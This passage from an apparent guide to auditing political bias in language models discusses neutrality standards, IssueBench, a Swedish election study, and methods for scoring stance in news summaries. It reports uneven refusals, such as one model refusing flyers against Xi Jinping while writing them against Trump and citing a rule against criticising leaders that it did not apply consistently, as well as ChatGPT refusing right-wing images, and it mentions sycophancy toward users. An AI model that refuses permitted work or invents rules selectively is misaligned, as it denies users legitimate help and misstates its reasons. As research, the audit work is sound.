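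The part about honesty is convincing for specific false claims. The part about values explains how a lean could arise, but developers choose which values to train for, so the lean isn't inevitable. Hagendorff also argues that left-led governments tend to do better on inequality, health and the environment. But these are mostly correlations, and a conservative could reasonably object to the choice of outcomes.

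Westwood and colleagues respond to the accuracy explanation by arguing that their topics mostly involve trade-offs between values, which facts alone can't resolve. Accuracy is even harder to use as an explanation for the party-name experiment by Chen and colleagues, since changing a motion's sponsor doesn't make it less true. Accuracy probably explains part of the lean on questions like what causes global warming, but not a preference on whether a carbon tax is worth its costs. An auditor can separate accuracy from political preference by checking an article's factual claims against evidence and scoring only its value judgements for balance.

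### Is political neutrality possible?

Fisher, Appel and colleagues (2025), in *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible*, argue that no standard can deliver full neutrality. They give several reasons:

- The idea of neutrality itself favours certain values, such as tolerance.
- The political spectrum has no neutral point, because moderate views are also a position.
- Staying silent helps whichever side is already stronger.
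- Nobody can fully verify the intentions behind an answer or predict its consequences.
- Models learn from biased data and biased raters, and because their output is partly random, even a model that is neutral on average will sometimes write a slanted text.

"Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible" draws on the philosopher Joseph Raz to argue that neutrality can be a matter of degree, so developers can still approximate it. The paper proposes eight ways to do so. A model can refuse to answer, give related information without answering, present all reasonable viewpoints, or take a side and label its bias. A whole system can treat all users alike, reflect each user's own views, or come with a public account of its leanings. The eighth way is to offer users many models with different biases.

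Refusing to answer is safe and clear but unhelpful. Presenting every viewpoint can overwhelm readers and make weak claims look respectable. A model that reflects its users' views may reinforce them, and it's doubtful whether this counts as neutrality. Such a model would agree with both supporters and opponents of a carbon tax, which is close to sycophancy.

The arguments that neutrality is impossible are not equally strong. Moderate views are also a position, so a model shouldn't simply argue for the centre, but an article can describe three positions without adopting the middle one. Randomness means that not every text can be perfectly neutral, but political bias is a tendency across many texts. Intentions are hard to verify, but an audit of outputs doesn't depend on them. The objection that neutrality rests on values such as tolerance is harder to answer, though Fisher and colleagues acknowledge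 that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept those values.

To say that one model is closer to neutrality than another, an auditor needs a measure of distance, and the six standards can rank the same models differently. Fisher and colleagues had GPT-4o classify its own answers to political opinion questions, and it labeled 99.3% of them as presenting several viewpoints. Yet Polarization Research Lab found that American readers saw OpenAI's models as the most slanted in its study. The two studies used different questions and different judges, so this is not a clean comparison, but an answer can list several viewpoints and still seem slanted. Calling a model more or less neutral therefore means little unless the auditor states the standard.

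### When a one-sided answer is right

Some questions call for a direct answer. Fisher and colleagues wrote 48 questions based on the articles of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which include a ban on slavery. They wanted direct answers, but Claude 3.5 Sonnet presented several viewpoints in 68.8% of cases. A balanced discussion of whether slavery should be legal would wrongly suggest that the matter is open.

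Most people want a model to take a side on both the Holocaust and racism, but for different reasons. The Holocaust is a fact supported by overwhelming evidence, so giving equal space to denial would be an error. The view that racism is wrong is a moral judgement, which no measurement can prove. The case for treating it as settled is that a fair debate presupposes that the people in it have equal worth. An article that treats the equal worth of some of its readers as an open question can't be impartial towards them all.

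This reasoning applies to fewer questions than people sometimes claim. Agreement that racism is wrong doesn't settle how many immigrants a country should admit or whether universities should consider race in admissions. An activist could call the other side's position racist to exclude it from the debate. The auditor should therefore decide whether each specific claim is contested rather than classify whole topics as contested or settled.

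Nobody has clear authority to decide which claims are politically contested. *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale* relied on senior experts, whose rules resemble those of newsrooms and public institutions, but the researchers don't present their definition as the only one or the best. In Free Systems' *AI's Political Architecture*, a co-author of the reader study by Westwood and colleagues writes that, without better tools, technology executives effectively decide which way models lean. Fulay and colleagues point out that a factual question can also become political over time, as climate change did, and that a political one can stop being controversial. An auditor can't avoid deciding which claims are contested, but she can publish her list and show how the results change if she reclassifies the doubtful ones.

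### Countries, leaders and other centres

A model could be balanced between Democrats and Republicans and still favour some governments over others. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) tested this with ten models. The Board, which reviews Meta's content decisions, asked them for protest flyers and satirical poems about the leaders and institutions of ten places. Five of these places, including China and Saudi Arabia, punish criticism of the authorities, while the other five, including Chile and the United States, rarely or never do.

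The models refused 34% of requests about the restrictive places and 14% of those about the permissive ones, although the researchers sent them all from Australia. Taiwan had an unusually high refusal rate for a permissive place. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote all five requested flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles III, but none against Xi Jinping. In some refusals, it cited a rule against criticising any political leader, which it evidently didn't apply to Trump. Grok 4 Fast refused none of the requests for flyers and poems.

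When the Board asked for opinions instead, the models were more likely to recommend supporting the permissive governments, so these refusals don't mean that the models preferred repressive ones. The models were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive countries, often because of the danger. An audit would have suggested a bias towards autocrats if it counted only refusals, and the opposite bias if it counted only recommendations of support. The Board can't tell whether the differences come from training data, deliberate restrictions or something else.

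A model's country of origin is also a poor guide to its preferences. *Do language models favor their home countries?* had four models rate six world leaders. China's DeepSeek rated Xi Jinping higher than the American and French models did, but it rated French President Emmanuel Macron higher than Xi. France's Mistral didn't rate Macron higher than the other models did. Ratings of Xi and China rose when the researchers asked in Chinese, so the results of an audit in one language may not hold in another.

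In the swapped scenarios of Abboud and colleagues, treatment was most uneven for China and Taiwan, followed by Russia and Ukraine. The two Qwen models, which are Chinese, were especially uneven in scenarios involving China. A left–right score would show none of this. A single axis can hide differences even in domestic politics. In *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026) found that closed commercial models were markedly more progressive on cultural questions than models anyone can download.

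The political centre also differs between countries. In the study by Chen and colleagues, the models were much closer to the core of the progressive parties in Norway than in the Netherlands, and in Spain they fell between the moderate left and the centre. Norway has taxed carbon emissions since 1991, so an article that takes such a tax for granted would be less partisan there than in the United States. An auditor who used American party positions to test a chatbot for Norwegian readers would measure its distance from the wrong centre.

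## Testing a model with realistic writing tasks

After choosing a standard, an auditor needs model output to apply it to. A political questionnaire is the quickest way to get some, and many researchers have used one. But ordinary users rarely give chatbots questionnaires. They often ask for articles, essays and speeches, and a model's questionnaire answers are a poor guide to the stance of those texts.

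### Why questionnaires predict written text poorly

The Political Compass Test consists of 62 statements, such as "the freer the market, the freer the people". The model has to strongly disagree, disagree, agree or strongly agree with each one, with no neutral option. The test's economic axis runs from left to right and its social axis from libertarian to authoritarian. *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (Röttger, Hofmann and colleagues, 2024) examined how much the results depend on how researchers give the test.

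Röttger and colleagues found 12 earlier studies, 10 of which had instructed models to pick one of the four answers. They left that instruction out and gave the statements to ten models. Four models never picked an answer, and none picked one for more than 76% of the statements. In a sample of 100 responses that did not fit the format, 63 presented arguments for both sides. Forcing a choice can therefore make a model appear to hold a position when it would normally write a balanced answer.

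Small differences in wording also changed the results. The researchers asked GPT-3.5 how it "perceives" each statement, then asked it to "state" its opinion. Its economic score moved from −1.5 to −3.2 (further left) and its social score from −1.9 to −4.4 (more libertarian). This shift was larger than the gap the test's website showed between Joe Biden and Donald Trump in 2020. Across ten wordings with the same meaning, GPT-3.5 gave contradictory answers on 23 of the 62 statements.

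The most relevant experiment for an audit compared multiple-choice answers with written text. The researchers prompted GPT-3.5 and a small Mistral model to write an opinion on each statement, in a blog post, an opinion piece or another open format. On 19 statements for GPT-3.5 and 23 for Mistral, the model's multiple-choice answers mostly agreed with the statement and its written text mostly disagreed. An auditor who used the questionnaire to predict the stance of the text would have been wrong about a third of the time.

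Most changes on economic statements were towards the right, and most on social statements were towards the libertarian side. But no statement went from disagreement to agreement, so the models may have been more willing to agree in the multiple-choice format, regardless of the statement's politics. The written test was not entirely natural either, because the researchers still told the models to take a clear stance.

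*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) defends the Political Compass Test as a consistent and practical way to compare many models, while accepting that it misses the detail of open-ended answers. The paper also cites earlier research in which models leaned the same way on different questionnaires. Even in the experiment with ten wordings, both models stayed in the left-libertarian quarter of the chart. A questionnaire can indicate the rough direction of a model's lean, but it can't show how strong the lean is or what the model will write about a specific issue such as rent control.

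Those two models are old, but newer ones have similar problems. Chatterjee found that models described themselves as centrist while their answers to the individual statements put them on the libertarian left. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) adds that the test's statements are not politically balanced, and that a single score mixes a model's usual lean with its adjustment to the user's inferred identity.

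### Building a test from real requests

The alternative is to have the model write the kinds of text that people actually request, and then measure the stance of each text. The procedure has six steps:

1. **Choose the issues.** Word each one without taking a side, for example "rent control" and not "the failure of rent control".
2. **Collect request templates.** Take real requests and replace the issue with a blank, as in "write a short article on ___".
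3. **Cross them.** Put every issue into every template, so that 50 issues and 200 templates make 10,000 requests.
4. **Sample the answers.** Send each request at least once, in a new conversation, and save everything that comes back.
5. **Classify the stance.** Label each text as for, against or neutral on its issue.
6. **Summarise by issue.** Calculate a score for each issue before combining any of them.

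Pairing every issue with every type of request makes the issues comparable. If one issue appeared mostly in requests for persuasive essays and another in requests for encyclopedia entries, the texts would differ even if the model had no bias on either issue.

For IssueBench, Röttger and colleagues started with 1.77 million opening requests from five collections of real conversations with chatbots. They removed requests that were not in English or were clearly irrelevant, such as programming questions, and used GPT-4 to find about 32,000 that concerned politics. A program then grouped similar requests into 396 clusters. The researchers discarded some clusters, including those of spam and very toxic requests, and named one issue, such as "the legalization of marijuana", for each of the remaining 212.

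The templates came from the same requests. GPT-4 picked out 8,700 that asked for help with writing, and four graduate students replaced the issue in each with a blank. They also deleted words that favoured a side but kept spelling mistakes and odd phrasing. For example, a request for a positive "poeem" about Donald Trump's indictment became "write me a poeem about ___". The process produced 3,916 different templates.

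IssueBench frames each issue in three ways: neutral ("capitalism"), positive ("capitalism being good") and negative ("capitalism being bad"). Combining 212 issues and these three framings with 3,916 templates gives 2,490,576 requests. The neutral framing tests which stance a model takes by default. The positive and negative framings test whether it will argue a side when asked.

An auditor doesn't need millions of texts. Röttger and colleagues later calculated that 250 templates with one answer each would have given almost the same results for each issue as their main test, at about a twentieth of the cost.

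The requests are realistic only for the people who made them. Several of the collections come from websites where people tried chatbots for free, and their requests may differ from those of a reporter or a party's press officer. An auditor who wants to know how a model behaves in a newsroom should collect templates there.

Realistic requests also give an auditor less control, because long texts can differ in topic, tone and length as well as in stance. Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026), in *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, kept more control by giving models sentences to classify. In one task, a sentence stated that a person had undisclosed business ties, and the model had to decide whether this was a conflict of interest. The researchers changed only the name, so the right answer stayed the same. Across 16 models, the answers tended to favor left-wing politicians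 over right-wing ones. This is strong evidence that the names affected the answers, but it doesn't show what models write about policies.

### Turning texts into a stance score

IssueBench rates a text's stance on a five-point scale. A text scores 1 if it presents only the case for the issue, 2 if it mostly does so but briefly mentions the other side, and 3 if it is neutral or balanced. A score of 4 means mostly against and 5 means only against. Refusals have their own label.

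The researchers used Llama 3.1 70B to apply these labels, and checked it on 500 texts that two of them had labelled by hand. It chose the same label as the humans for 387 texts (77%). In about half of its errors, it confused "only" with "mostly" on the same side. If those two labels count as one, it agreed with the humans on 89% of the texts. It put only three texts on the opposite side from the one the humans chose.

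The classifier had more trouble with neutral texts. It recognised 54 of the 93 in that sample and labelled most of the others as mildly for or against. Such errors could make a balanced model look opinionated, although they went in both directions about equally often. In a later sample of 900 texts from the main test, the classifier labelled almost the same number of texts neutral as the human did (156 and 157).

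The simplest stance score for an issue is the number of texts for it minus the number against it, divided by all texts. It runs from −1, if every text is against, to +1, if every text is in favour. Suppose an auditor puts "rent control" into 200 templates, collects one answer to each, and gets these invented results:

| Label | Texts |
|---|---|
| Only for | 40 |
| Mostly for | 50 |
| Neutral or balanced | 60 |
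| Mostly against | 24 |
| Only against | 16 |
| Refusal | 10 |

There are 90 texts for rent control and 40 against it, so the score is (90 − 40) / 200 = +0.25. The margin of error is about 0.11 either way, so the lean is unlikely to be due to chance.

That margin assumes 200 separate templates. If the auditor had instead collected five answers to each of 40 templates, the five answers might nearly always share a stance. She would then have little more information than 40 texts provide, and the margin would be closer to 0.24. Adding templates therefore usually reduces the margin more than collecting extra answers to the same request.

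An auditor should publish the number of articles for, against and balanced along with the score, because very different models can get the same score. A model that writes 200 balanced articles about rent control scores 0, and so does one that writes 100 articles for it and 100 against it, even though every article from the second model is one-sided.

Some researchers leave out refusals and give more weight to one-sided texts, counting "only for" as +2, "mostly for" as +1 and so on down to −2. On that scale, the same counts give (80 + 50 − 24 − 32) / 190, or +0.39. This score measures the strength of the stance as well as its direction, but it depends on the distinction between "only" and "mostly", which the IssueBench classifier often got wrong.

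A positive score means support for the issue as worded, which can be a left-wing or a right-wing stance. Before averaging scores for rent control and tax cuts, the auditor has to reverse the sign of one.

### What IssueBench found in the models of 2024

The IssueBench results mostly describe models from late 2024, which their developers have since replaced. Every model had a clear tendency on more than 70% of the issues, though on many of these it tended to write neutral text. GPT-4o-mini rarely took a side on the ethics of abortion, but it consistently wrote in favour of gender-inclusive language and of reducing carbon emissions, both of which divide Americans.

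The models were very similar, including two that the researchers added in July 2025. They differed most on China. DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen, both Chinese models, often wrote neutrally about internet restrictions in China, while the other models were mostly critical.

On the 20 issues with voter data, the models' scores did not simply match those of Democratic voters. On the death penalty, for example, Democratic voters were almost evenly split, with a score of −0.04, but the models scored around −0.5. The voter figures come from volunteers on the website iSideWith, who may not represent either party's voters well.

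The positive and negative framings showed that most of these tendencies were only defaults. GPT-4o-mini consistently wrote favourable texts on request for 167 of the 212 issues and unfavourable ones for 197, though it often added unrequested points from the other side. Across all the models, the more often a model wrote wholly favourable texts about an issue by default, the less often it wrote wholly unfavourable ones on request (a correlation of −0.58). A user who disagrees with a model's default may therefore get a weaker text than one who shares it.

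### The Swedish election study

In *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance*, Bruinsma, Fredén and colleagues (2026) applied the method to newer models before Sweden's parliamentary election of September 2026. They took 97 policy statements from three online voting guides, which also list the positions of the eight parties in parliament, and added 10 of their own. They put these into 77 IssueBench templates, translated into Swedish, with neutral, positive and negative framings. This made 24,717 requests, which they sent once to each of six models in July and August. Of the 148,302 answers, 146,350 were usable texts and the rest were blank.

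Gemini 2.5 Flash labelled the texts on the IssueBench scale. The researchers have not yet finished checking its labels against human ones, so the size of its errors on Swedish text is unknown.

The table shows the results for the neutral framing. A model has a clear tendency on an issue if at least half of its texts received the same label.

| Model | Issues with a clear tendency (of 107) | Mostly neutral texts | Mostly one-sided support | Average correlation with the other models |
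|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 52 | 31 | 21 | 0.82 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 49 | 11 | 38 | 0.81 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 70 | 43 | 27 | 0.82 |
| Mistral Large | 53 | 22 | 31 | 0.79 |
| GPT Chat Latest | 84 | 77 | 2 | 0.77 |
| Grok 4.3 | 59 | 9 | 50 | 0.63 |

Claude, DeepSeek, Gemini and Mistral had similar profiles. GPT Chat Latest, the ChatGPT model, wrote neutral text far more often, but when it took a side, it favoured much the same issues as those four. Grok differed more in which issues it supported.

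None of the models had a clear tendency against any of the 107 statements. This is suspicious because the statements included both leaving the EU and adopting the euro. The wording of the requests is a likely reason. The paper's English example of a neutral request is to write an essay "on why Sweden should adopt the Euro", which invites support. Similarly, the five models other than Grok tended to support both introducing a third legal gender (+0.83 on a scale from −2 to +2) and repealing the Gender Recognition Act (+0.79), which are politically opposed proposals.

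The comparison between models is more reliable, because all six received the same requests. Grok leaned against a third legal gender (−0.46) and strongly supported repealing the act (+1.92). Both positions are conservative, but one is against a proposal and the other is for one, so a greater readiness to agree can't explain the difference. Grok was also more favourable than the other models to banning burqas and niqabs in public, sending children to prison, and deporting foreigners for minor offences. The widest gap was on requiring health and education staff to report undocumented migrants, where Grok scored +1.22 and the others averaged −0.03.

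These were defaults too. The models complied with 83% to 93% of requests for a text in favour of a statement, depending on the model, and every model complied with at least 97% of requests for a text against one.

Bruinsma and colleagues also measured the average distance between each model's scores and each party's positions. The centre-left Social Democrats were closest to all six models, but by small margins. Grok was almost exactly as close to the Moderates, the prime minister's centre-right party. The researchers compared each model's distances to every pair of parties and found no statistically significant differences after correcting for the number of comparisons.

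The distances are also hard to interpret. The voting guides give each party a position of −2, −1, +1 or +2 on each statement. A model that scored 0 on every statement would be 1 point away from a party that merely agreed or disagreed with each one, and 2 points away from a party that completely agreed or disagreed. The measure therefore makes cautious models look closer to parties with milder positions, whichever side those parties are on. This could partly explain why the Social Democrats came out closest.

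The study provides good evidence that, in Swedish, Grok leaned further right than the other models on migration, crime and gender. It doesn't establish that any model favours a party, or that all of them are neutral between parties. An average over 97 issues can hide a strong lean on the few issues that decide someone's vote.

### Three ways to score text

Besides using a judge model to label the stance of a model's texts, researchers have compared the texts' wording with that of politicians and asked readers from both parties to rate the texts.

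| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge model | A few hundred texts labelled by hand, then a small fee per text | Mislabels balanced or mildly slanted texts |
| Similarity to politicians' language | A large collection of speeches, then almost nothing per text | Mistakes the vocabulary of a topic for a political stance |
| Readers' ratings | Thousands of readers, and a new survey for each set of models | Reflects readers' own views and misses what a text leaves out |

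#### Judge models

Label quality depends heavily on which model is the judge. Röttger and colleagues compared 13 models on their 500 hand-labelled texts, using an accuracy measure on which 1 is perfect. With the best instructions for each, Llama 3.1 70B scored 0.77 and GPT-3.5 scored 0.46. Gemini 2.5 Flash, which they tested later, scored 0.82. A judge's errors can also lean in one political direction. Sakhawat and colleagues found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning.

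#### The language of politicians

Rozado (2025), in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems*, used speeches in the US Congress from 2010 to 2022 to find 1,000 two-word phrases typical of each party. Democrats were more likely to say "gun violence" and "affordable care", while Republicans were more likely to say "balanced budget" and "southern border". He then had models write thousands of policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and measured whether their use of these phrases was closer to that of Democrats or Republicans. All 20 chat models were closer to the Democrats.

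To test the method, Rozado applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets. The results correlated strongly (0.80) with how far left or right the ratings company AllSides judged each outlet to be. This suggests that the method can rank sources, but not that a score of zero means neutrality. A model that Rozado trained to be right-wing used only slightly more Republican than Democratic language. He suggests that the Democratic phrases may be more common in everyday speech, which would make an ordinary text seem to lean left.

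The method also doesn't measure what a text argues. An article that opposes new gun laws may mention "gun violence" ten times. The method needs enough phrases to compare, so it suits large collections better than single articles.

In *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025) had GPT-4 write short essays on 19 political themes from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. They compared the essays' meaning with a program instead of relying on a list of phrases. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes and to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy. But the left- and right-wing essays show only how GPT-4 portrays each side. If its right-wing essays are caricatures, its general essays will seem far from the right even when they are balanced.

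#### Readers from both parties

In the reader study by Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, participants compared pairs of answers without knowing which models had written them, according to the Polarization Research Lab. They made 180,126 assessments. Stanford Graduate School of Business reports that participants saw nearly all the models as left-leaning on 18 of the 30 questions. One widely used model leaned left on 24 topics, according to the abstract quoted by Marginal Revolution.

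Readers' ratings measure whether people on both sides think a text is slanted, which the other methods can only approximate. Hiding the model's name also prevents participants from judging the company instead of the text. But the researchers used only one wording per question, so they could not show that readers would perceive the same slant if the request were worded differently. Developers may also have replaced the models by the time such a study is published.

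#### When the methods disagree

Rozado ranked the 20 chat models by combining the phrase comparison, a judge model's labels, the tone of comments about politicians, and questionnaires. Google's Gemini 1.5 models ranked as the most biased, but readers in Westwood and colleagues' study perceived Google's Gemini models as the most neutral. The two studies used different questions and may have tested different versions of the models, which could explain the disagreement. The difference in methods could also explain it. To test whether the methods are responsible, an auditor could have a judge model score all of her texts and ask readers from both parties to rate a random sample of them.

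### Recording refusals

A model can also favour a side by refusing to write for the other. In early 2024, Motoki and colleagues asked ChatGPT for images of their 19 themes. It refused to create the right-wing version for racial equality, racial disparities and the acceptance of transgender people, but did not refuse any left-wing version.

ChatGPT refused on the grounds that the images could spread stereotypes, misinformation or bias. To check this, the researchers asked it to write a scene about a scholar who requests such an image, and then to create the image. It complied, and the results contained nothing obviously offensive. This weakens the stated reason for refusing, though the story may have led ChatGPT to draw something milder than the original request would have produced. The evidence is three image refusals by an old model, so it doesn't show how often current models refuse to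 write text. In the Swedish study, models refused fewer than 1% of requests.

To detect one-sided refusals, an auditor has to request both sides and record every outcome. Suppose she asks for 100 speeches in favour of stricter limits on immigration and 100 in favour of looser ones, with these invented results:

| Outcome | Stricter limits | Looser limits |
|---|---|---|
| Argued the requested side only | 70 | 90 |
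| Argued it, but added opposing points | 8 | 6 |
| Refused | 20 | 2 |
| Blank or technical error | 2 | 2 |

The model refused to write for one side ten times as often as for the other, but every speech it did write took the requested side. If she looked only at the finished speeches, she might conclude that the model treats both sides alike. She should report each side's refusal rate next to the stance score.

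A model may reasonably refuse to write for one side of an issue more often than the other. In the IssueBench test, the smallest Llama model mostly refused to write positively about 24 issues but negatively about only four. The test's 212 issues include racism and domestic violence, and issues like these probably account for many of the 24. Unequal refusals are therefore useful evidence of political bias only on issues where both sides have a legitimate case.

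Blank answers need their own category. Of DeepSeek's 24,717 answers in the Swedish study, 1,720 were blank, nearly all because the model had reached its length limit before producing any visible text. The software had recorded these requests as completed, so the researchers discovered the problem only later. Counting the blanks as refusals would have raised DeepSeek's refusal rate from 2.9% to almost 10%. An auditor should resend these requests and report how many stay blank.

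## Testing news articles, summaries and encyclopedia entries

News reports and encyclopedia entries mostly report what happened and seldom argue for a policy. Their slant lies in which facts the writer includes, what comes first, whom the writer quotes and which terms describe the people involved. Stance labels work well for essays and speeches but can miss all of these choices.

### Two accurate reports of one event

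Suppose a city raised its minimum wage a year ago and has now published a study of the effects. Two reporters write about the study, and neither makes a mistake:

| | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Low-paid workers earn 9% more after wage rise | Restaurants cut 400 jobs after wage rise |
| Person quoted | A cook who has paid off her debts | An owner who dismissed two waiters |
| Pay rose by 9% | First paragraph | Last paragraph |
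| Restaurants cut 400 jobs | Last paragraph, as "2% of jobs" | First paragraph |
| More restaurants opened than closed | Second paragraph | Omitted |
| Teenagers lost most of the jobs | Omitted | Second paragraph |

Neither report says whether the wage rise was a good idea, so a judge model could label both as neutral. An auditor who read only report B would not know that more restaurants had opened than closed. To find an omission, she needs to compare the report with another source, such as the city's study or another report of the same event. She can then list the facts in the study and record whether the report includes each one, how early, and in what words.

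One omission is weak evidence of bias, because any short report leaves out most of its source. If a model wrote reports on 100 studies and left out 60% of the facts that help one side but only 30% of those that help the other, that would be evidence of bias.

### Pairing each machine-written article with a human one

Trhlik and Stenetorp (2024), in *Quantifying Generative Media Bias*, compared machine-written news with human articles on the same events. They chose 2,100 human articles, 300 on each of seven subjects, including politics, religion and guns. Each came with a short summary by a journalist or editor. The researchers asked nine models to turn each summary into a 250-word news article in three versions (ordinary, left-wing and right-wing), which produced 56,700 articles.

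Classifiers then estimated the probability that each article was right-wing or left-wing. The researchers calculated:

alignment = P(right) − P(left)

shift = alignment of the machine-written article − alignment of the human one

Suppose a human article scores 0.30 for right and 0.35 for left, so its alignment is −0.05. The machine-written version scores 0.20 and 0.45, so its alignment is −0.25, a shift of −0.20 to the left. If the classifier rates every article 0.1 too far left, both alignments contain the same error, and it cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

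The results are dated, since the newest of the nine models came out in early 2024. Most of the instruction-tuned models moved the articles to the left, GPT-4 the furthest, while the base models stayed closer to the human originals. When asked for right-wing news, most of the instruction-tuned models produced articles near the centre instead. The base models didn't respond consistently to either political instruction.

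The design is still useful because an auditor can repeat it with any new model, but she should give the model more source material. The summaries had at most 500 characters, so the models had to invent most of each article, and the experiment tested what they added more than what they left out. A newsroom would learn more by giving a model a reporter's full notes and comparing the result with the article the reporter wrote from them.

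Pairing also removes only the errors that affect both articles equally. If a classifier mistakes the usual style of machine-written text for a left-wing style, every machine-written article will seem to have moved left. Trhlik and Stenetorp included sport as a control because it seldom involves politics, yet they report a leftward lean regardless of the news category. If that includes sport, some of the measured shift probably came from style. They repeated the scoring with language models as judges and found broadly the same pattern, so a quirk of one classifier can't explain the whole shift.

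### Summaries of one article

Kennedy, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Left, Right, or Center?*, had nine newer models summarise 1,000 news articles, split equally between left, centre and right according to labels from the ratings company AllSides. Each model wrote four short summaries of every article: one faithful to the original, one centrist, one left-leaning and one right-leaning. Gemini 3 Pro then labelled the summaries. The table shows how often the commercial models' summaries received the label the researchers had asked for.

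| Model | Left-leaning on request | Right-leaning on request |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 95.3% | 83.4% |
| GPT-5 | 88.8% | 60.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 84.5% | 61.3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 64.4% | 52.7% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 51.9% | 32.4% |

When a summary didn't match its intended political leaning, Gemini usually labelled it centrist and rarely put it on the opposite side. Kennedy and colleagues suggest that cautious safety training makes models default to centrist language.

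The judge, Gemini, could also be responsible. In a separate test on 12,000 full articles, all the commercial models, including Gemini, chose the centre label too often. Gemini's reported agreement score implies that it matched about 47% of the AllSides labels, when guessing would match 33%. Only 41% to 44% of the commercial models' faithful summaries received the same label as the original article, but a judge that is right about 47% of the time on full articles could hardly have scored them much higher.

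### Summaries of several articles

*When Bigger Isn't Better* reports almost the opposite problem. The study collected 742 articles about 181 events and tested 13 open models. When a model received equal numbers of left-leaning, centrist and right-leaning articles, a classifier rated only 4% to 22% of the resulting content as centrist, compared with the expected third. The small Qwen2.5 models leaned left and the large Gemma 3 models leaned right. For the four Llama models, the right-leaning share was 50% to 56%.

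A third is a doubtful benchmark, however, because the researchers had no human-written summaries of these events and couldn't check how the classifier would rate a fair one. A careful editor's summary that quotes both parties might also get a low centrist score.

The study's measure of omission is more directly useful. It is the share of people, organisations and places named in the source articles that the summary also names. Instructions to summarise fairly lowered this share in all three model families. A model can apparently make a summary seem fairer by leaving out some of the people involved. An auditor should calculate the share separately for each political side, because the overall figure doesn't show which side's names were left out. Whether the left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning source articles came first made no significant difference.

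### Answers to questions about the news

*NewsBench* tests how chatbots answer questions about current events, which is a different task from writing an article. In May 2026, its researchers sent 3,135 requests to four models with web search. Judge models scored the answers by standards that experts in journalism, policy and intelligence developed.

| Model | Answers that passed on neutrality | Lean of the failures that had one | Answers without a false claim | Source quality (0–100) |
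|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 83.0% | 4.9 times as often left | 75.4% | 78.8 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 82.2% | 12.7 times as often left | 58.9% | 81.5 |
| GPT-5.5 | 74.8% | 15.5 times as often left | 91.1% | 74.3 |
| Grok 4.3 | 70.1% | 4.2 times as often right | 57.1% | 73.7 |

The ratios in the third column are easy to misread because they leave out every answer that passed. Claude failed on neutrality in 17.8% of its answers, so even if every failure had a clear lean, about 16.5% of its answers would lean left and 1.3% right.

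Claude cited the best sources on average, but about 41% of its answers contained at least one false claim, compared with 9% for GPT-5.5. Part of the gap is due to length, since Claude made 17 checkable claims per answer and GPT-5.5 made 14. The accuracy figures are less certain than the neutrality ones, because the experts often disagreed about whether a claim was false.

The judge model agreed well with the experts on neutrality. But Forum AI, the organisation behind NewsBench, keeps its full decision rules private, so an outside auditor can't repeat the test exactly.

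### Why the results point in different directions

These studies variously describe machine-written news as left-leaning, centrist, or partisan in a direction that depends on the model. They also scored the text in different ways:

| Study | Text | Scorer | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trhlik and Stenetorp | Articles written from a short summary | Trained classifiers, then judge models | Most instruction-tuned models moved left |
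| Kennedy and colleagues | Summaries of one article | Gemini 3 Pro | Many summaries labelled centrist |
| *When Bigger Isn't Better* | Summaries of several articles | Classifier trained on AllSides labels | Little centrist content, direction varied by model family |
| *NewsBench* | Answers to questions | Judge models checked against experts | Most answers passed, failures leaned left except Grok's |

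Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between models. The same judge scored all four chatbots in NewsBench, and only Grok's failures leaned right.

One study found many centrist summaries and another found few. Differences between models are a less convincing explanation, since both studies tested Llama 3.1 8B. The tasks differed, and combining several articles may produce more partisan text than shortening one. But the scorers differed too. Gemini tends to assign the centre label, while the classifier in *When Bigger Isn't Better* seldom did. Running both scorers on the same few hundred summaries would show how much of the disagreement comes from the scoring, and would cost far less than another study of new models.

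The labels also mean different things. An AllSides centre label describes a position between left-leaning and right-leaning news, while a pass in NewsBench means the answer followed the rules for that type of request, which sometimes call for a one-sided text.

### What a classifier learns from outlet labels

Researchers need thousands of labelled articles to train a classifier, and the easiest way to label them is to give each one its publisher's political rating. *When Bigger Isn't Better* labelled its source articles this way. This method labels even a plain report of a warehouse fire as right-leaning if a right-leaning outlet published it.

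When articles are labeled by outlet, a classifier can learn to predict the labels without measuring slant. If one outlet puts "Mr." before surnames and another ends each article with an appeal for donations, the classifier can use those habits to identify the outlet. It can also use dates. If most of the right-leaning examples come from 2013 and most of the left-leaning ones from 2018, it can predict the label from the names of politicians who were in the news at the time.

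A bias classifier trained on articles from news outlets is less reliable for machine-written news, which doesn't come from an outlet. The classifier can only rate the text by its resemblance to the outlets in the training data. An article about the minimum wage might score as centrist because it reads like a news agency's report, or as left-leaning because it reads like a magazine's, regardless of which facts it leaves out. It may also mention people and events that were unknown when the training articles were published.

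A classifier can be unreliable even if it is trained on individually labelled articles. Trhlik and Stenetorp trained two classifiers using a collection of such articles together with German news, and one erred towards the left and the other towards the right. They averaged the two because this gave the least biased results on their test articles, but the errors might not cancel out on machine-written text.

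An auditor can check for this by leaving whole outlets out of the training data. Suppose a classifier with three labels correctly labels 85% of articles from outlets it has seen and 45% of those from new outlets. Since guessing would be right 33% of the time, most of its accuracy above chance came from recognising outlets. The auditor can check for reliance on dates by training on older articles and testing on newer ones. She should also test the classifier on pairs like the two minimum-wage reports, written in the same style, to see whether it can tell them apart by their choice of facts.

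### How Grokipedia's articles differ from Wikipedia's

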